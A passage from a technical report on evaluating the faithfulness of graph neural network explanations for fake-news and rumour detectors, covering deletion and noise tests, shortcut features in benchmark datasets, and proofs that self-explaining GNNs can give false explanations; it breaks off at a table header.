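The score can also help estimate how large an explanation should be. If an explainer ranks the parts correctly and the important ones matter equally, the score rises as the explanation grows to include them and eventually falls as it takes in unimportant ones. With suitable settings, the turning point gives the right size. Zheng and colleagues found this to be roughly true for images of digits that filled 10% to 25% of the picture.

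### Retraining without the explanation

GInX-Eval goes further and adapts the model to each explainer's deletions. For every graph in the training and test sets, it deletes the share $t$ of edges that the explainer ranked highest. It then fine-tunes the trained GNN on the reduced training graphs and measures accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{TestAcc}(t).$$

A high score means that the model could not recover without those edges. A second score rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

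$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big].$$

EdgeRank is 0.3 if accuracy drops by 0.3 in the first step and then stays level, but only 0.06 if the same drop comes in the last step.

With fine-tuning, deleting edges in reverse order of importance no longer lowered accuracy on the house-and-grid graphs, while deleting the planted patterns lowered it sharply. Deleting edges at random removed more information than deleting them in the order given by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or PGExplainer. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as the planted patterns, but so did random deletion on every dataset except one. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges. Because the test rarely distinguishes the correct answer from random deletion, it is weak evidence that an explainer is no better than chance.

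Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a detector recognises false rumours about Michael Essien by his name alone, and a faithful explainer highlights the name. The tester deletes the name from every thread and retrains. The new detector can learn to use "Ebola" or the sceptical replies instead, so its accuracy does not fall and the name appears uninformative, although the original detector relied on it alone. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the test rewards explanations that are true to the data. Amara and colleagues' own results suggest that a model finds substitutes easily. After they deleted a random half of the edges in the MUTAG molecules, the retrained model still reached 85% accuracy.

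Zheng and colleagues also object in *F-Fidelity* that the pattern of deletions can reveal the label. If an explainer tends to pick direct replies in false rumours and deeper replies in true ones, the retrained model can tell the two apart by where the gaps are. The explanation then looks unimportant because the model can still classify the rumours without it.

### Noise in place of deletion

Another way to remove information is to overwrite it. *Zorro* argues for this with an example of four nodes whose features lie between −2 and 3. The model predicts class 1 if the features sum to zero or more. Replacing everything outside the explanation with zeros lets even an empty explanation pass the sufficiency test, because the features then sum to zero. Changing one of those zeros to −1 makes the empty explanation fail.

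The paper's measure, RDT-Fidelity, therefore fills everything outside the explanation with random values and asks how reliably the prediction survives. In essence, it is

$$P\big(\Phi(X_S, Z) = \Phi(X)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's prediction, $X_S$ is the part of the input in the explanation, and $Z$ is random noise in place of the rest. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a signal one can discard and still reconstruct it.

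We can work this out for the toy thread by drawing each replacement value from its four features: −1, 0, 1 and 4.

| What we keep | Share of random fillings that leave the verdict at "fake" |
|---|---|
| A | 0.89 |
| S | 0.73 |
| Nothing | 0.64 |

A scores best, as it should, but keeping nothing scores 0.64, so a score of 0.7 alone would mean little. The scores also depend on the noise, and A's drops from 0.89 to 0.38 if the replacement values are only −1 or 0. RDT-Fidelity leaves the reply tree whole, which avoids the loose branches that deletion creates. But it depends on the tester knowing which random replies are reasonable, and random word weights produce posts that no one would write.

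Noise can also go inside the network. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, an explainer published in August, start from the fact that most explainers turn down an edge by multiplying its message by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. This takes away the message's content and also makes it smaller. If a layer has two equally strong messages and an explainer silences one, the average squared size of the messages is halved. Later layers then receive unusually weak signals, and the prediction may change because of that. NICE instead blends the message $m$ with a random one, $\epsilon$, of the same length:

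$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon.$$

The direction of $\epsilon$ is random, so its dot product with $m$ averages to zero, and the expected squared length is $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2$.

To compare the two methods, Luo and colleagues kept either the known correct explanation or a random one of the same size, and suppressed the rest of the graph. These figures measure how much the prediction worsened on two sets of molecules, where the tasks concern the number and size of rings.

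| | Correct explanation kept | Random explanation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ring count, masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Ring count, noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest ring, masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Largest ring, noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues count the low figures for noise as a success, including those for random explanations, since the network stays close to its normal state. But if the prediction survives about as well with random edges as with the correct ones, the noise may be too mild to reveal which edges the model needs. That would be a serious weakness in a deletion test. NICE is an explainer rather than a test, though, and it recovered known answers better on average than its competitors.

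### What removing an edge does inside a GNN

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that, for many GNNs, deleting an edge can mean two different operations, which this report has so far treated as one. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the model then recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as how many neighbours a node has. Message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero.

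The toy model adds up messages, so both operations give the same mean of 1.25. If each post instead takes the average of its own feature and its neighbours', the intact thread has a mean of 1.

| Edge between S and A | S | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted from the graph | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Kept, but carrying zeros | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

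Deleting the edge pushes the thread towards "fake", while silencing it pushes the thread towards "real". The difference arises mostly at A. After the deletion, A has no neighbours and keeps its full feature of 4, but when the edge is only silenced, A still averages over two nodes.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always agree if a layer meets two conditions: adding zero messages never changes the result, and the weight on each message does not depend on which other edges exist. GIN, which sums its messages, satisfies both. A GCN (graph convolutional network) divides each message by a factor based on the number of neighbours at both ends, and attention networks share out weights that add up to one, so both break the second condition. For layers that sum weighted messages, the gap at node $v$ in the first layer is

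$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\, E \setminus U} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $U$ the removed ones, $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}$ its weight. The sum runs only over edges that remain. The two operations differ, in other words, because deleting one reply gives the others more weight. Bi-GCN consists of GCN layers, so the problem applies to it.

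An explainer also removes edges, or turns them down, while it is working out its ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore built two rankings with Integrated Gradients, one based on each operation, and tested both rankings under both operations. The score is

$$F_{OP} = \int_0^{0.5} \Big[\Phi(G) - \Phi\big(T_P(G, U_q(r_O))\big)\Big]\, dq.$$

$O$ is the operation used to produce the ranking $r_O$, $P$ is the operation used in the test (written $T_P$), $U_q$ is the top-ranked share $q$ of the edges, and $\Phi$ is the model's raw score for its predicted label. A larger $F$ means that removing the top-ranked edges lowers the score more.

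They trained models on nine datasets, with ten random seeds and two to five layers. With GIN, the two tests agreed to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts. For the other two types of GNN, they could use 11 combinations of dataset and model, and in nine of these, each ranking did better under the operation it came from. These are five of the 11 (GATv2 is an attention network).

| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking under structural deletion | Lead of the message ranking under message suppression |
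|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In the last two rows, the message ranking scored higher in both tests. In the other rows, which ranking scores higher depends on how the tester removes edges. The choice of output also matters. The pattern held in nine combinations for the raw score and for the probability, though not the same nine, and in eight for the margin over the other labels.

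Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim to rank explainers, and their results for GNNExplainer are less consistent. The same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two operations in seven of the 11 combinations, and neither operation always gave the higher score. When they built a separate GNNExplainer ranking with each operation, each ranking beat the other on the test that used its own operation in only four combinations. GNNExplainer also starts from random values, and repeated runs on one graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. A moderator who ran it twice on the same rumour thread could therefore see different replies highlighted.

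The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, suppresses messages rather than deleting edges. A researcher who runs it and then deletes edges is testing the explanation on a kind of removal it was not built for, which should worry anyone comparing published scores.

Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither operation correct in general. For a rumour detector, I would use message suppression to test whether the model used what a reply passed on, and structural deletion to see how the verdict would change if the reply had not been attached there. Suppression has its own distribution shift, since it can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. A tester also needs to report which direction was suppressed, because a link carries messages both ways. In the original toy model, suppressing only the message from A to S gives a mean of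 1.5, and suppressing only the one from S to A gives 2.25.

### Judging explanations by performance on new data

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, from February 2026, drops the deletion test altogether. It uses an explainer's output to train a new GNN, with a penalty whenever the prediction is sensitive to nodes outside the explanation. It then tests this GNN on graphs that differ from the training data, for example heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage gain over a GNN trained without such guidance:

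$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%.$$

If guidance raises balanced accuracy on the new graphs from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is 10%. The experiments covered 11,200 models, eight explainers, two synthetic datasets and two sets of molecules.

The reasoning is that the true cause of a label still predicts it when circumstances change, while accidental correlations do not. The score therefore measures whether an explanation is true of the world, and a faithful explanation can score low. If a detector relies on Essien's name, the faithful explanation is the name, but a new model that concentrates on it will do badly on rumours about anyone else, so the explainer gets a low score even though it reported the detector's flaw accurately.

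The idea also assumes that part of the graph determines the label. This can hold for molecules, since a chemical group can make one toxic, but replies to a story do not make it false. They are reactions that may change with the platform or the topic even when the facts stay the same. The score could still help people who build detectors find cues that carry over to new events.

### Reply trees

None of these papers tested its method on the spread of news. The closest data are the Reddit-Binary threads that Di Mauro and colleagues used, where each node has its number of connections as a feature but no text.

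Distribution shift is probably less of a problem when testers delete single words, as Chin and Lee did to test CT-LRP, than when they delete whole replies. The original Bi-GCN represents a post as a list of 5,000 word weights, most of them zero, so a post that loses the word "hoax" still looks like an ordinary post. This fits the finding that text classifiers tolerate missing words, but a graph model that averages over hundreds of short posts may react differently from a text classifier given a single film review.

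Amara and colleagues' reversed ranking would be an easy check. It would mean deleting as many of CT-LRP's lowest-ranked words as it had highlighted, then measuring the share of verdicts that change. If that share is close to the rate for the highlighted words, either the detector is reacting to the damage caused by deletion or the ranking is wrong. In both cases, the original rate is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

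## Control experiments: do the detectors need the graph?

An explanation that highlights a few links in a propagation graph suggests that the detector's verdict depended on who passed the story to whom. Researchers can partly check this without an explainer by scrambling the links or leaving them out, then testing whether a detector can still separate fake stories from real ones.

In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) ran several such controls on the UPFD versions of PolitiFact and GossipCop.

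### Five graph networks and one without a graph

Karn and Jensen trained five GNNs. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are general-purpose networks, while GCNFN and GNNCL come from earlier work on fake news. For comparison, they also trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which never receives the edges. It averages the features of all the nodes in a graph and passes the result through two ordinary network layers. All six models used the same node features, which the language model BERT computed from text.

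They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the stories into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives accuracies with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
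| MLP, no graph | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

On GossipCop, four of the five GNNs beat the MLP by less than one percentage point. The fifth, GCNFN, beats it by 5.3 points, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. But GCNFN also attaches text features to the output of its graph layers, so its lead may come from that extra use of the text. Giving the MLP the same text features would help test this.

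The PolitiFact results are harder to interpret. The best GNN leads the MLP by 8.4 points, but GCN does worse than the MLP. The dataset has 314 stories, about 31 in each test part, so an 8.4-point lead amounts to two or three stories per part.

The paper's text gives higher accuracies for the MLP than the table does, 93.87% on GossipCop and 80.93% on PolitiFact, without explaining the difference. Those figures would shrink both gaps to about two points. Karn and Jensen's conclusion that the MLP nearly matches the GNNs fits these figures better than the table's PolitiFact column.

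A detector can get most of its accuracy without any edges, at least on GossipCop. Karn and Jensen plotted the node features and found that fake and real stories already formed separate groups. They suggest that celebrity gossip uses emotional language that BERT captures well. Another possible reason is that many of the real stories came from a single publisher, E! Online.

### Rewired edges and shuffled features

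In a second control, Karn and Jensen rewired the edges at random but kept each node's features. Accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%, and on PolitiFact it rose well above 70% for most models.

These graphs have little structure. Over 75% of the nodes are one step from the news story. On average, the story connects directly to 77% of the other nodes in a GossipCop graph and 61% in a PolitiFact graph. Dou and colleagues also had to estimate the edges when they built UPFD, so the result doesn't show that the real sharing paths were uninformative.

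The opposite control kept the edges and shuffled the node features across the whole dataset. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance, but GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80%. Karn and Jensen think these two relied on graph size or density, which differ between fake and real stories. In a tree, size determines density, because a tree with $N$ nodes always has $N - 1$ edges.

A small calculation suggests why GCN could do this when GAT and GraphSAGE could not. Suppose every node has a feature of 1, so the features carry no information, and every sharer connects directly to the story. GCN divides each message by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ count the connections of the two nodes, including one from each node to itself. After one round without learned weights, the mean over all nodes is 0.89 for a story with seven sharers and 0.69 for a story with 49, so GCN's output reflects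 the size of the graph. GAT and GraphSAGE average over neighbours, so they produce the same number for both stories.

A detector that relies on graph size is a problem for most of the explainers described earlier. If it labels a story with 50 shares "fake" and one with 20 shares "real", no particular share is the reason for the verdict. An explainer that must return a few edges or accounts will still return some, and a moderator could easily mistake them for culprits.

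Karn and Jensen also built synthetic graphs to check that GNNs can use structure when it matters. In one class, the nodes formed densely connected groups, and in the other they formed stars around a hub.

| Node features | Result |
|---|---|
| Clearly different between classes | All models nearly perfect, including the MLP |
| The same features, shuffled across graphs | MLP at chance, GNNs fairly stable |
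| Correct for 80% of nodes, corrupted for 20% | GNNs better than the MLP |
| Random noise | MLP at chance, GNNs much better |

The GNNs led by up to 20%, which shows that they could learn from edges. But telling a dense group from a star is much easier than telling the reply tree of a false rumour from that of a true one.

### Edges that a model uses without needing them

Karn and Jensen trained new models on the altered graphs, so their experiments don't show that every picture of decisive edges in a GossipCop detector is false. The models trained on rewired graphs show that high accuracy is possible without the real edges, but a model trained on the real edges may still use them.

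Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, found that the two can come apart. They studied networks that update each node by

$$h_i^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i^{(k-1)} + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j^{(k-1)} + b\Big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $b$ is a constant, and each layer has its own learned weights. Such a network can ignore the graph by setting $W_2$ to zero. In one task, the label depended only on the sum of the node features, and the edges were random. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the random edges and 97.5% when the researchers trained it without any. It would have done better to ignore the edges, but it used them anyway. In related experiments, $W_2$ ended up larger than $W_1$ on every type of graph that had edges. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also proved that even unlimited training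 data doesn't guarantee that a GNN will learn to ignore an irrelevant graph.

A GCN applies the same weights to a node and to its neighbours, so its calculations always use the edges. Bi-GCN consists of GCN layers, so it uses the edges whether or not they improve its accuracy.

An explanation that highlights edges could therefore be faithful even if the detector would have been just as accurate without them. But high accuracy is no reason to believe that the edges mattered, so a claim that particular edges were decisive needs separate evidence.

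### Rewiring the input to a fixed detector

The missing experiment is to train a detector on real graphs, freeze it, and then rewire the graphs it receives. For a story $G$ with predicted label $y$ and $K$ rewired copies $\tilde{G}_k$, one could measure

$$D(G) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|f(G)_y - f(\tilde{G}_k)_y\big|,$$

the average change in the probability of that label. All the posts and their words stay in place, so a large change would mean that the arrangement of the links affected the output.

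The toy thread's four posts can be joined into a tree in 16 ways. The mean ranges from 1.5, when every other post connects to C, to 4, when every other post connects to A. All 16 trees get the verdict "fake", so someone who recorded only verdicts would conclude that the links were irrelevant, even though the score more than doubles between the two extremes. Removing all the links lowers the mean to exactly 1 and changes the verdict to "real", so the verdict in this thread depends on whether the posts are linked but not on which tree links them.

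The next step would be to test the explanations by rewiring, for each story, the links that an explainer ranked highest, and then the same number of links that it ranked lowest. If the explainer is right, the first change should usually affect the detector's output more. If neither change affects it, the top-ranked links were not decisive. Keeping every rewired graph a tree with the same number of direct replies would limit the distribution shift that complicates deletion tests.

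*Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features* describes a comparison of accuracy with real edges, random edges and random features, which is close to the first step. But it doesn't report the accuracies from this comparison, make clear whether the models were retrained, or compare the results with explanations.

### Evidence that graphs help

That paper, from December 2025, is also evidence against Karn and Jensen's conclusion. It adds two numbers to each node's features: degree centrality, the share of other nodes it connects to, and the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours connect to one another. According to the abstract, this raised the F1 score on PolitiFact from 0.775 to 0.834. On GossipCop, the score fell from 0.955 to 0.945.

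The improved model also used a different type of GNN and a different pooling step, so the new features may not explain the improvement. The clustering coefficient should have contributed nothing, because UPFD's graphs are trees, in which no two neighbours of a node are connected. Degree centrality could have helped, but perhaps only as another measure of size. An account with one connection has a degree centrality of $1/(N-1)$, which depends only on $N$, the number of nodes in the graph.

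Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, report much larger gains. They compared GNNs with logistic regression, support vector machines and MLPs on seven datasets in English, Indonesian and Polish, using the same word weights for every model. The best GNN outperformed the other three types of model on every dataset. On a collection of 44,900 news articles, for example, its F1 score was 96.8%, compared with 73.2% for the MLP.

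The edges in these graphs connect texts that use similar words, so they don't show how a story spread. The baselines also look unreliable. The MLP's score of 73.2% has a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with 0.2 for the GNN. A standard deviation that large means some of the MLP's runs did no better than guessing, and a fair comparison would first require finding out why.

The evidence that detectors need the graph is stronger for links between stories. *Nothing Stands Alone* (Jeong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) linked stories that were shared by the same user, spread at about the same time, or mentioned the same person, organisation or event. Its model reached 91.1% accuracy on PolitiFact, while three versions of UPFD, which treat each story's graph separately, reached 79% to 80%. Removing the shared-user links reduced accuracy the most, to 85.2% on PolitiFact and from 97.5% to 90.0%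 on GossipCop.

This suggests that knowing what else a story's audience shared is useful, at least in these datasets. But an explanation of such a model would have to point to other stories and the accounts that connect them. A diagram of one story's retweets would leave out the most informative links. The model may also use these links as shortcuts, for example by using shared users to recognise E! Online's audience on GossipCop.

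Reply trees have more structure than UPFD's retweet graphs, but they are still shallow. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* reports that 64% to 78% of replies in four rumour datasets answer the source post directly, and that most of those receive no answer. The paper's averages imply that these unanswered direct replies make up 57% to 73% of all replies. Removing a growing share of them left Bi-GCN's accuracy steady or slightly higher, so most of a typical thread may be unnecessary for detection.

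The same paper also found signs that structure helps. Its detector learns by comparing randomly thinned copies of each thread. On Twitter15, accuracy was 0.867 when the thinning tended to spare the deeper discussions, and 0.837 when it removed posts at random. Ignoring the direction of replies also lowered the detector's accuracy. The effect on Bi-GCN was tiny; it scored 0.942 on Weibo with directions and 0.940 without them. These tests used random splits, and none of the compared models used the same post features without edges.

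Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* that adding fake interactions to a story's social context can change the detectors' verdicts.

### Shortcuts through names, dates and sources

A detector may not need the graph or any evidence of falsehood if its dataset contains an easier clue. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, traced several such clues to how researchers collected the data. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labeled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". As with the Essien threads in PHEME, a random split lets a detector score well by learning the name.

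Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors with and without this overlap. Four of the detectors use the way a post spreads. The four labels were roughly equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The last column gives results for a simple classifier that received only the number of interactions and the length of time they covered.

| Dataset | Accuracy, events shared between training and test | Accuracy, events kept separate | Interaction count and time only, events kept separate |
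|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | 44.2% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | 55.6% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | 26.9% |

On both Twitter datasets, predictions based only on the amount and duration of attention a post received beat all eight detectors. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier collections, each with its own typical pattern of spread. In Twitter16, every post from one of these collections is labelled "true", and those posts spread quickly and drew fewer interactions. On PHEME, which has a single source, the same two numbers were almost useless. On the Twitter datasets, an explanation based on how a post spread could therefore be faithful to the detector and still reveal only which collection the post came from.

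Wu and Hooi also built a model that averages the words of the source post and its comments and ignores who replied to whom. On Twitter15, with events kept separate, it reached 48.7% and Bi-GCN reached 42.8%, a modest win because both models were wrong more than half the time. The graph-free model also did better on Twitter16, but on PHEME it reached only 32.6%, compared with 43.4% for Bi-GCN.

Dates cause a similar problem. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, found that in both Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from periods that don't overlap, so any word that dates a post can reveal its label. They trained BERT to separate rumours from non-rumours in Twitter16. Its F1 score was 91.5% with a random split and 47.2% when it was trained on earlier posts of each class and tested on later ones.

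Near-copies of training posts partly explain BERT's accuracy on the random split. In an error analysis, 26 of the 83 test posts closely matched a training post, and BERT classified 25 of these correctly. But it also classified 53 of the other 57 correctly, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation. Shared topics probably account for much of the rest. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) also found severe problems with temporal clues in both Twitter datasets.

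In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) extended the test to Bi-GCN, comparing it with a BERT model that received only the source post. The results are accuracies, with four labels for the Twitter datasets and two for Weibo.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Older posts for training, newer for testing | Newer posts for training, older for testing |
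|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, BERT | 0.615 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Twitter15, Bi-GCN | 0.838 | 0.415 | 0.498 |
| Twitter16, BERT | 0.598 | 0.380 | 0.428 |
| Twitter16, Bi-GCN | 0.854 | 0.489 | 0.517 |
| Weibo, BERT | 0.918 | 0.889 | 0.809 |
| Weibo, Bi-GCN | 0.892 | 0.843 | 0.762 |

On Weibo, BERT did better than Bi-GCN in every test, even though it was given no replies. On the Twitter datasets, Bi-GCN led by 22 to 26 points with random splits but by only 5 to 13 with chronological splits. Even that smaller lead could come from the words in the replies rather than the links between them.

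After removing the source posts from the input, they concluded that current detectors depend too heavily on those posts and neglect the replies. Reliance on the source post is also one possible reason why deleting the posts highlighted by node-level methods changed so few verdicts in Chin and Lee's tests of CT-LRP.

If a detector learned to recognize the Paul Walker posts by his name, a faithful explanation would highlight the name, as in the Essien example. Replacing "paul walker" with another name throughout a test thread and rerunning the trained detector tests whether it relies on the name. If the verdict changes but the explanation did not include the name, the explanation missed something the detector used.

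## Theory and counterexamples: when a model's own explanation is false

Self-explaining models also need such checks, even though they predict from the part of the graph that they display. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* that several well-known models of this kind can classify every graph correctly while giving only explanations that are irrelevant to the label.

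Azzolin and colleagues write such a model as

$$f(G) = g(e(G)),$$

where the selector $e$ picks the explanation $R = e(G)$ from the graph $G$, and the classifier $g$ predicts the label from $R$ alone. (Kakkad and colleagues use $g$ for the selector.) The classifier never receives the rest of the graph, but the selector does.

### What GSAT's training rewards

GSAT, one of the models that the proof covers, gives each node $u$ a score $p_u$ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that node. Training minimises

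$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda \sum_{u} D(p_u), \qquad D(p) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\log\frac{p}{r}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes every node score that departs from a default value $r$. A node at the default adds no penalty, and a node with a score of 1 adds $\log(1/r)$, which is about 0.36 when $r = 0.7$. Highlighting ten nodes adds ten times the penalty of highlighting one, so training favors short explanations.

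The penalty depends only on the scores, so it is the same whether a highlighted node decides the label or has no effect on it.

### A perfect model with a false explanation

Suppose every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each label. Azzolin and colleagues call this an anchor set. The presence of an anchor doesn't help predict the label, because every graph contains all of them. But the selector can infer the label from the whole graph and pass the classifier the anchor that stands for it. The classifier then only has to learn which anchor stands for which label.

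In the proof for GSAT, this model is always right, so its classification loss is zero. It highlights one node, so its penalty is $\lambda \log(1/r)$. If every score must be either $r$ or 1, and at least one node must have a score of 1, no model can have a lower total loss. The false explanation is therefore an optimal solution to the training problem, while a faithful explanation that needs ten nodes has a higher loss. Similar arguments cover LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

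A second theorem drops the requirement that the same nodes occur in every graph. Each label can have its own collection of small subgraphs, as long as every graph contains at least one from its label's collection and no subgraph belongs to two collections. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, the five models can do at least as well by presenting them as explanations instead.

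Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the first theorem with a synthetic dataset, RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes connected at random, plus one green and one violet node with no connections. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. Their example model is

$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue} \\ \text{violet} & \text{if blue} > \text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R = \text{green} \\ 1 & \text{if } R = \text{violet.} \end{cases}$$

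For a graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, the selector counts the colours and shows the green node, and the classifier outputs 0. A user would conclude that the green node led to the verdict, though every graph labelled 1 also has a green node. Swapping green and violet in both formulas gives another perfect model with the opposite explanations.

### Standard tests on explanations known to be false

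Deletion tests can miss this. Here is what happens to the example model on that graph when a tester alters the input and reruns both the selector and the classifier.

| Change to the graph | Node shown | Answer | How the explanation looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Green | 0 | – |
| Keep only the green node | Green, since 0 red ties with 0 blue | 0 | Sufficient |
| Delete the green node | None that the classifier recognises | Undecided | Necessary |
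| Delete some edges | Green | 0 | Sufficient |
| Delete two red nodes | Violet | 1 | Not sufficient |

The green node gets the maximum score for both necessity and sufficiency. Only the last change, which removes part of the rest of the graph, shows that the answer depends on the red and blue nodes.

To measure how often real tests fail like this, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately produced accurate models with false explanations. The explanations were green or violet nodes in RBGV, background patches in graphs made from handwritten digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in the MUTAG molecules, and a comma or full stop in short texts labelled by sentiment. The table gives the percentage of these false explanations that each measure rejected, as a range over GSAT and two other models, SMGNN and DIR. A higher percentage is better.

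| Measure | RBGV | Digits | MUTAG | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid−, keeping only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+, deleting the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Partial deletion of edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swapping the rest for that of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

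On MUTAG, about 95% of the false explanations passed Fid+. Necessity tests like Fid+ are poorly suited to this problem because the classifier depends on the signal. If it has learned that a carbon atom means one label, removing the carbon will change its output, no matter how little carbon had to do with the selector's decision.

Zheng and colleagues' partial-deletion score did well on digits but missed nearly everything in the short texts. It deletes edges but keeps every node, so it cannot expose a model that relies on the nodes.

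An explanation can also match human expectations and still be false. In another experiment, two models, SMGNN and GSAT, classified images of digits with coloured patches in two corners. Each digit had its own patch colour. The explanations highlighted the digit, as people would expect, but the models relied on the patches. When the researchers gave the patches another digit's colour, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. A rumour detector could likewise highlight a sensible reply while relying on the profile of the account that posted the story.

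### The extension sufficiency test

Azzolin and colleagues designed the test in the table's last row to consider every graph between the explanation and the full input:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

Here $d$ measures how much the output changes. The explanation stays fixed while the tester tries different combinations of everything else. Because the score is a maximum, one altered graph that changes the verdict is enough to reject the explanation. An average could hide such a graph if most other alterations had little effect on the output.

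There are too many combinations to try, so the test samples 50. Each sample keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. With three red nodes and two blue ones, a sample has a 19% chance of leaving more blue than red, so 50 samples will almost certainly expose the green node. With 60 red and 30 blue, the chance is about 0.05% per sample and 2% over all 50. Lopsided graphs like this probably explain why the test caught only about half of the false explanations in RBGV. With more samples, the share it caught for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other measures stayed at or below roughly 17%.

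A test this strict will also reject some good explanations. In the toy thread from earlier, reply A has a feature of 4, and the verdict is "fake" if the mean is above 1. A passes the ordinary tests for necessity and sufficiency. But if we delete the source post S and keep A, B and C, the mean is exactly 1 and the verdict becomes "real", so the extension test rejects A. No detector would ever receive that graph, because its three replies have no source post. The explanation made up of S, A and the link between them passes, since the mean never falls below 2.25.

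Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot tell whether a model is using a hidden reason or reacting to a strange graph. They would rather reject some faithful explanations than accept false ones. To check how often the test rejects faithful explanations, they also produced models whose explanations contained everything needed for the label, such as all the red nodes in a graph with a red majority. The test rejected 1% of these explanations on RBGV and between 1% and 7% on digits. The swapping test rejected between 35% and 93% of them, so its 99% rejection rate on false explanations is weak evidence that it can tell false explanations from faithful ones.

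They did not run this check on MUTAG, where they could not be sure what the models needed. Deleting a random half of a molecule leaves something very unlike a molecule, so distribution shift may explain part of the 94% to 97%.

The test doesn't penalize an explanation for including irrelevant parts of the graph. An explanation passes as long as it includes everything relevant, so one that consists of the whole graph always passes.

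### False explanations from ordinary training

The theorem shows only that a model can end up with a false explanation, so Azzolin and colleagues trained the three models in the normal way, with settings that favoured short explanations. The theorem does not cover DIR because DIR always keeps a fixed share of the nodes; they set this share very low. The last column describes examples from individual training runs.

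| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by the extension test | What the explanations showed |
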